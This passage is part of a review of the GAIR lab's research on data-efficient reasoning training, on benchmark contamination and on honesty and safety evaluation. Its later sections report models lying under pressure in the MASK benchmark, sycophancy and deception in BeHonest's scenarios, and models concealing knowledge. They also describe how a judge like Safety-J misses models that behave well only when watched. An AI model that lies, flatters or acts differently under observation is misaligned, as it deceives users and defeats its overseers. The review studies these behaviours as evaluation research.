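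It is therefore doubtful that the February LIMO beat OpenThoughts at mathematics. It probably came close with less than 1% as many examples, which would still be remarkable. OpenThoughts also covers science, code and puzzles, so some of its examples were not meant to improve mathematics scores.

### Does it work on other models?

The software company Red Hat tried LIMO's data on several smaller models within days of its release. Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite models didn't improve much, but Microsoft's Phi-4 improved significantly. Red Hat concluded that the method was "very model-dependent" and that Qwen-32B already had strong mathematical ability for it to refine.

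Red Hat also tried keeping LIMO's problems but replacing the solutions. Phi-4 solved about half the problems using a search method that tries many partial solutions. Red Hat turned these solutions into examples with backtracking and trained Phi-4 on them, but the model then solved fewer AIME24 problems than before. Training on the correct solutions alone left its performance about the same. LIMO's solutions were two to three times longer than Phi-4's and came from stronger models. The hard problems were evidently not enough without LIMO's solutions.

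GAIR found the same weakness in small models. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 817 LIMO examples. The model's MATH500 score rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, but its AIME24 score fell from 16.7% to 15.8%. Training on s1, a similar set of 1,000 examples from another group, produced the same AIME24 score.

Ye and colleagues can reply that the hypothesis applies only to models with enough knowledge, and a small Llama that fails to improve may not meet that condition. This is reasonable, and the Qwen1.5 experiment supports it. But GAIR offers no way to tell whether a model has enough knowledge except by training it and seeing the result, so almost any failure can be blamed on a lack of knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is harder to explain this way, since Alibaba built it specifically for mathematics. Either a 7-billion-parameter model can't hold enough knowledge for AIME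 problems, or using long thoughts takes something besides knowledge.

Small models do improve with much more data. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on growing portions of a new dataset, OpenThoughts3. The model's AIME24 score rose from 15.0% to 54.3% after 100,000 examples and 69.0% after 1.2 million. Scores on many tests were still rising at that point. They included LIMO and s1.1 (an update of s1) as small-data comparisons, and report that OpenThoughts3 outperforms existing datasets across the range of sizes. LIMO is therefore a poor guide to how much data to collect for a model of this size.

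### Had Qwen already seen the problems?

If a model's pretraining data included the test problems, a few examples might help it recall answers rather than reason. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this overlap by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

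| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody could guess the exact wording of half the problems in MATH500, so the Qwen models must have been trained on many of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when given only the first 60% of the question.

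Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model behind LIMO, but it belongs to the same family as the models they tested and probably learned from much of the same text, so LIMO's scores of 94.8% and 95.6% on MATH500 are weak evidence of reasoning. AIME24 is less affected, although a fifth of its problems, six out of 30, still are.

The best reply to the contamination objection is LIMO's score on the 2025 AIME, which memorization can't explain because the exam took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5. The code page for GAIR's *LIMO* (2025) gives 44.6% for the 817-example model, or about 13 of the 30 problems. That is 12.5 points below its AIME24 score, and either contamination of AIME24 or harder problems in 2025 could explain the drop. LIMO also improved on problems in Chinese, despite having none in its training data. On the 2024 Chinese high school league competition,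 the February version scored 75.4%, against 27.3% for the base model. Contamination probably inflated LIMO's scores, but most of the improvement looks real.

### Extending the idea

#### LIMR: fewer problems for reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could also manage with fewer problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from the MATH dataset and recorded the reward for each problem in every pass through the data. They then gave each problem a score:

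s = 1 − Σ(rₖ − aₖ)² / Σ(1 − aₖ)²

Here rₖ is the reward for that problem in pass k, and aₖ is the average reward across all problems in that pass. A problem scores 1 if its reward matches the average in every pass, and 0 if the model solves it every time, since training on it then changes little. Keeping only problems with scores above 0.6 left 1,389.

A new model trained on those problems scored 32.5% on AIME24, the same as a model trained on the full set, and 78.0% on MATH500, where the full-set model scored 76.6%. A model trained on a random selection of the same size scored lower, at 25.8% and 66.0%, so the choice of problems mattered.

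Computing the scores requires a training run on the full set, so the method saves training only if the selected problems are used again, perhaps for other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that reproduced over half of MATH500 in Wu and colleagues' test. Its MATH500 score rose even when they trained it with random rewards, which they attributed to recall of memorized answers. The comparison with randomly selected problems is still useful because both runs used the same model, but the size of the MATH500 gain is a poor measure of any improvement in reasoning.

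#### LIMI: fewer examples for agents

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2025) applied the idea to agents that write software and carry out research tasks. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on 78 tasks until each task succeeded, and the team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, on the records of this work. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training on 10,000 examples from another dataset gave only 47.8%.

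The dataset has only 78 records, but they average 42,400 tokens each. The total, about 3.3 million tokens, is more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The training data may also overlap with the test. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their queries with a project to build the board game Gomoku in stages, ending with an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks has almost the same description. If that project was among the 78 training examples, part of the gain came from training on a test task.

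The gains on other benchmarks are much smaller. Xiao and colleagues report an overall average of 57.2% for their model and 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but without AgencyBench, the seven remaining scores average 45.6% and 42.1%. Without GAIR's command-line tools, the averages were 50.0% and 48.7%. The 78 examples seem to have taught the model to do a certain kind of task with certain tools. They are much weaker evidence for the general principle of machine autonomy that the paper draws from them.

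#### OctoThinker: preparing Llama

*OctoThinker* (2025) tried to give models the background that LIMO depends on. Llama models had responded poorly to reinforcement learning, so GAIR added a stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The team first trained the models on 200 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). It then split the training into branches with different mixtures of data and gradually lowered the rate, which strengthens the effect of the new data. According to Wu and colleagues, this substantially improved Llama's mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning.

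This supports LIMO's claim that pretraining determines what later training can achieve. It also shows the limits of training on only 800 examples, because a model without the right background may need billions of tokens before a small dataset helps much. That background depends on more than the amount of mathematical text. Ye and colleagues cite Llama 3's large share of such text as an example of rich pretraining, yet Llama was the family that needed the extra stage.

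### Eliciting or teaching?

GAIR argues that a few hundred examples draw out a reasoning ability the model already gained in pretraining, rather than teaching it to reason. One way to check this is to measure how performance changes as the number of examples grows. If the model already has the ability, its performance should rise after a few examples and then level off, whereas a model that is still learning should keep improving.

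By that standard, fine-tuning can both elicit reasoning and teach it. LIMO's 32-billion-parameter model made most of its gain in the first 400 examples, which looks like elicitation. The smaller Qwen model in Guha and colleagues' experiments kept improving past 100,000 examples, which looks more like learning. Their Llama 3.1-8B model also seems to have learned, rising from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME24 after 100,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a similar split in GAIR's own results, with the smallest fine-tuning sets working best on larger models and reinforcement learning on selected problems helping smaller ones.

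An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the two are hard to separate. They generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and used 700 of them for reinforcement learning. When rewarded for accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so the training did more than make the model give its existing good answers more often. They think the model learned to combine single arithmetic steps that it could already do reliably. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same training, never passed the best of its own 16 attempts.

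## What has GAIR contributed to alignment and evaluation?

LIMO depends on what a model already knows, and GAIR could measure that only by training the model. The lab had faced a similar problem in its earlier work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. That work, mostly from October 2023 to July 2024, includes a method for teaching models to say "I don't know", an honesty benchmark and two models that grade other models' answers.

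### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition of honesty on Confucius's saying that wisdom is saying you know when you know, and that you don't when you don't. An honest model therefore answers the questions it can answer and declines the rest. This is close to the usual view in the field. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines honesty as self-knowledge (recognising what one knows and doesn't know) and faithfully expressing that knowledge.

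It is hard to find out what a model knows, even with its full training data, because models don't memorize all of that data and can fail to use what they did learn. Yang and colleagues therefore used correct answers as a proxy for knowledge. They asked a model the same questions before and after honesty training and sorted each response as correct, wrong or "I don't know". If the model answered a question correctly before the training, they treated the answer as known.

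They then defined three measures:

- **Prudence** covers the questions that the original model failed to answer correctly, leaving out any that the trained model now gets right. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.
- **Over-conservativeness** covers the questions that the original model answered correctly. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.
- **Honesty** = ½ [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)].

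Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions, and training teaches it no new answers. After training, it declines 30 of the 40 questions it can't answer and 6 of the 60 it can. Its prudence is 30/40 = 75%, and its over-conservativeness is 6/60 = 10%. Its honesty is the average of its prudence and 100% minus its over-conservativeness, which is ½ (75% + 90%) = 82.5%.

A model that never declines to answer scores 50% for honesty, and so does one that always declines, so 50% is the baseline. The honesty score doesn't fall if training makes a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Yang and colleagues regard this as forgetting rather than dishonesty and track it with a separate accuracy score.

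#### Training and results

The main experiments used Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 8,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model answered each question ten times, and the share of correct answers served as an estimate of how well it knew the answer. Yang and colleagues turned these estimates into training data in three ways:

- *Absolute* treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The model trains on a correct answer to each known question and on an apology for each unknown one.
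- *Confidence* does the same but puts a statement of certainty before each known answer, either in numbers ("I'm about 90% confident") or in words ("I'm fairly confident").
- *Multisample* keeps all ten answers and replaces each wrong one with an apology. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten thus produces nine answers and one refusal.

The table gives the results on other TriviaQA questions, in percent.

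| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because its prompt, which the trained models also received, told the model that it could decline. Training raised honesty by 8 to 15 points over this baseline. Stating confidence in words looks like the best compromise, since it lowered accuracy by less than half a point. However, Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the stated confidence was accurate, so answers marked "90% confident" may not be right nine times out of ten.

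The habit of declining to answer carried over to some new questions. Yang and colleagues asked the models who had written each of 1,000 scientific papers from 2023, which the models could not have known. The original model never declined, while the version that stated its confidence as a number declined 87% of the time.

The training carried over poorly to multiple-choice questions, where a model can always guess. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the version that stated its confidence in words declined only 2.6% of the questions it couldn't answer. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised that share to 79% for the Multisample version, but it then also declined 45% of the questions it could answer. The learned behavior evidently depended a good deal on the form of the question.

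In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the correct answers to questions it didn't know, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. Its accuracy on easy questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell to 87.7%, while the honesty-trained models stayed at about 96%. This fits the view that teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know also teaches it to make things up.

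Honesty training made the model only slightly less helpful. On 1,320 requests for summaries, emails, code and other everyday tasks, GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10 on average, and two of the honesty-trained versions 8.61 and 8.56. Scores for code fell more, from 6.11 to about 5.7, though a second automatic judge found little change there. The share of safe responses to 700 risky prompts barely changed.

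#### What correct answers can't reveal

A correct answer is an imperfect sign of knowledge, since a model may guess correctly or fail a question only because of its wording. The results also depend on the cut-off, which Yang and colleagues set at one correct answer in ten. When they raised it, the model became more reliable but declined more questions that it could have answered.

False beliefs are a deeper problem for GAIR's measure. A model that has learned from its training data that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president is being honest when it says so, but the measure counts the answer as a failure of prudence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between honesty and truthfulness, but assume that a wrong answer on general trivia is more likely to be an invention than a sincere mistake. That is plausible for trivia but less so for subjects with many popular misconceptions.

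They also assume that models don't usually give wrong answers when they know the right ones. If a model did hide its knowledge, the method would classify the hidden answers as unknown. Training would then reward the model for saying "I don't know", and its honesty score would rise. The method is therefore suited to reducing invented facts but not to catching deliberate concealment.

### BeHonest and the problem of lying

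Six months later, *BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) widened the definition of honesty. It tested nine models with a benchmark of ten scenarios covering self-knowledge, deception and consistency.

The models did badly on self-knowledge. They declined between 22% (ChatGPT) and 50% (Mistral-7B) of a set of unanswerable questions when they were not told that they could decline. A second measure credited both correct answers to known questions and declining unknown ones. GPT-4o scored highest, but Chern and colleagues note that high scores came almost entirely from correct answers. The measure therefore reflects knowledge more than honesty.

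The deception tests cover two forms of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user. In another test, a model has to mislead a burglar about which object is valuable, or help the burglar mislead the police. GPT-4o always deceived the burglar and never helped deceive the police. The seven open models helped the burglar in 62% to 100% of attempts. A test based on the party game Werewolf requires a model to conceal its secret role. GPT-4o did so 97% of the time and Llama 2 13B 7%.

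These rates are hard to interpret. Llama 2 13B often gave away its role by mistake, so its low rate reflects a lack of skill. GPT-4o was playing the game as instructed. Misleading a thief also worsens a model's overall deception score in BeHonest, although many people would prefer a model that misled the thief.

To test consistency, the benchmark varies the format of a question or replies to an answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong suggestion. When challenged this way, GPT-4o kept its original choice 94% of the time and Llama 3 70B 34%. Keeping a wrong answer also counts as consistent. Chern and colleagues say they can't separate dishonest inconsistency from inability, which makes this part of the benchmark closer to a test of reliability than of honesty.

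#### Lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish lying from being wrong. They put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is true. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure prompt, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by an earlier false claim.

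In the published ranking, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest.

Ren and colleagues challenge both of GAIR's honesty papers. They group *Alignment for Honesty* with work on truthfulness, which typically doesn't test whether a model says things it knows to be false. They cite BeHonest as an example of fictional or game-like tests that don't directly measure lying. The second criticism is fair for BeHonest's Werewolf and burglar tasks, but less fair for its sycophancy tests, which, like MASK, compare a model's answers with and without pressure. Unlike MASK, those tests don't check that the answer given without pressure is a stable belief.

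However, MASK doesn't replace GAIR's first measure, prudence. A model that confidently invents an author for an obscure paper, and gives the same name every time, isn't lying by MASK's definition, but it still misleads the user. GAIR designed prudence to detect this kind of error.

### Auto-J and Safety-J: models that judge models

Having people grade model responses is slow and expensive, so GAIR trained models to do it. *Auto-J* (2023), a general judge with 13 billion parameters, can score a single response or choose between two, and it explains its judgement in a written critique. GAIR tested it on 58 kinds of request and added a smaller version for Chinese and English in December 2023. GAIR also used Auto-J to evaluate its own work, as the second judge in the helpfulness test described above.

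*Self-Judge* (2024), by another group, describes GAIR's Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4. GAIR later warned about this kind of dependence in its o1 work. The *Self-Judge* group trained a judge without GPT-4's scores.

*SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Huawei researchers, applied the idea to safety. Safety-J reads a request and a response in Chinese or English, labels the response safe or unsafe, and writes a critique. Many earlier safety filters gave only a label, which doesn't help a developer understand or fix the problem.

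Its training set has 19,030 pairs of requests and responses, about 10,400 of them in Chinese. Most come from existing datasets, but the team generated 4,363 Chinese examples to cover sensitive subjects, such as politics, that open datasets left out. Three human experts labelled the pairs or checked existing labels, and settled disagreements, about 13% of cases, by majority vote. Llama 3 70B then wrote critiques to match the English labels, and Qwen-72B-Chat did the same for the Chinese ones. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data.

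To check the critiques, Liu and colleagues had human experts write reference critiques for a set of test cases. They used Qwen-72B-Chat to split each critique into single claims and judge what share of Safety-J's claims were factually correct (precision) and what share of the reference claims Safety-J had included (recall). The same procedure guided further training. The first two versions of Safety-J had learned from the larger models' critiques. For each of the next three, the two best versions so far wrote critiques for the same cases. The team then used preference training to teach the better version to favour its own critiques over the runner-up's. This signal is coarse because even a poor critique from the better version counts as the preferred one.

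Safety-J agreed with human labels 84.1% of the time on average across five test sets, compared with 78.8% for ShieldLM 14B, a rival safety judge, and 77.6% for GPT-4o. About half of the lead over ShieldLM comes from WildSafety, a test set that GAIR built. On the other four sets, Safety-J averaged 82.1% and ShieldLM 78.9%, though Safety-J is half the size. Safety-J's critiques also scored much higher than those of Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter general judge. On the Chinese cases, the combined score for precision and recall was 80.0 for Safety-J and 37.1 for Auto-J.

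Qwen-14B-Chat gave safe responses to 42 of 100 difficult Chinese requests. After it revised its responses using critiques from Safety-J, 78 were safe, compared with 51 using critiques from ShieldLM.

Safety-J writes its label before its critique, so the critique explains a decision already made and doesn't show how Safety-J reached it. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order, accuracy fell by up to 6.2 points. Training on critiques still improved the labels by 0.4 to 3.7 points. Safety-J also handles only single exchanges, and the team considered attacks designed to fool it less relevant because they expected developers to control its prompts. A company using it to screen live conversations would face both longer exchanges and such attacks.

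### Catching models that trained on the test

GAIR's benchmark-leakage study has probably held up best of these papers. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether models had been trained on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Developers may train models on each benchmark's training questions but should not train them on its test questions.

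The method looks for signs that a model recognises the exact wording of a question:

1. ChatGPT paraphrases the benchmark three times, keeping the reasoning and changing the wording.
2. The researchers measure how well a model predicts the original text and the paraphrases. One measure is *perplexity*, which is low when the text doesn't surprise the model. The other is *n-gram accuracy*: from five random points in each example, the model has to continue the text, and the researchers count how often its next few tokens match exactly.
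3. They calculate the relative drop between the original and the paraphrases, δ = (original − paraphrase) / original. For perplexity they reverse the subtraction, because lower is better.
4. They subtract the drop on the test questions from the drop on the training questions.

For example, a model might score 38.47% on the original training questions and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. If paraphrasing lowers its score on the test questions by only 10%, the difference of 34 points suggests that it saw the training questions. Subtracting one drop from the other corrects for the fact that paraphrasing alone can make text harder to predict, which should affect both sets about equally.

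Xu and colleagues checked the method by training Mistral-7B on 1,000 benchmark questions and comparing these with 1,000 it hadn't seen. The difference between the two sets was close to zero before training and clearly larger afterwards.

They then examined 31 models and concluded that about half may have been trained on benchmark training data, often without their developers disclosing it. The Aquila2, InternLM-2 and Qwen families showed the strongest signs of this, while Llama models showed almost none. The most direct evidence came from Qwen-1.8B, which correctly continued the text at all five points tested in each of 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 MATH test examples. Wu and colleagues later found similar evidence in newer Qwen models.

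A low score doesn't rule out that a model trained on the benchmark, for two reasons. If the model saw both the training and the test questions, the two drops may cancel out. Exact matching can catch some of these cases, but it fails if developers reformatted the questions before training. Aquila2-34B was accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, yet its exact-match score was low because it wrote "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols.

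Xu and colleagues proposed a Benchmark Transparency Card, on which developers would declare how they had used each benchmark. The detection tool has had at least some use outside the lab. *CodeMMLU* (2024), a test of how well models understand code, used n-gram accuracy to check for leaks.

GAIR also used the method on its own benchmark, *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has 11,163 problems in English and Chinese from 62 competitions in mathematics, five natural sciences and computer science. The researchers found very few leaks and withheld the answers to most of the problems. They also graded individual steps on a sample of 96 problems, where many models got some steps right before reaching a wrong answer.

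At the launch in June 2024, GPT-4o came first with 39.97% overall and 28.67% in mathematics, and open models struggled to reach 20%. Those scores are now out of date. Small open models have far overtaken GPT-4o on AIME24, and competition problems with known answers no longer show where the best models fail.

### After 2024

GAIR appears to have done less work on honesty and safety after Safety-J. Safety was a check within later projects rather than their main subject, as when the lab used Safety-J to test its model distilled from o1. Yixiu Liu, joint first author of Safety-J, went on to lead the paper on automated architecture search. In November 2025, the repositories displayed on GAIR's GitHub page included tools for testing agents, a model that generates images with text, and LIMOPro, a project in the LIMO line. This list also suggests a move away from honesty and safety, though it is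 weaker evidence than a full publication record. GAIR has continued to work on evaluation, with agent benchmarks and the 2026 paper on how models misread tables.

The alignment work also leaves out the threats that most worry researchers concerned with catastrophic risk. One is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Chern and colleagues mention models that escape human control as a reason to study honesty, but none of BeHonest's ten scenarios tests whether a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. The scenarios assign the model a deceptive role or put social pressure on it. *Alignment for Honesty* sets lying aside, but says researchers will need to consider it soon as models improve. Safety-J judges the text of a single response, so it can't detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, or an agent that does harm through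 a series of harmless-looking steps.
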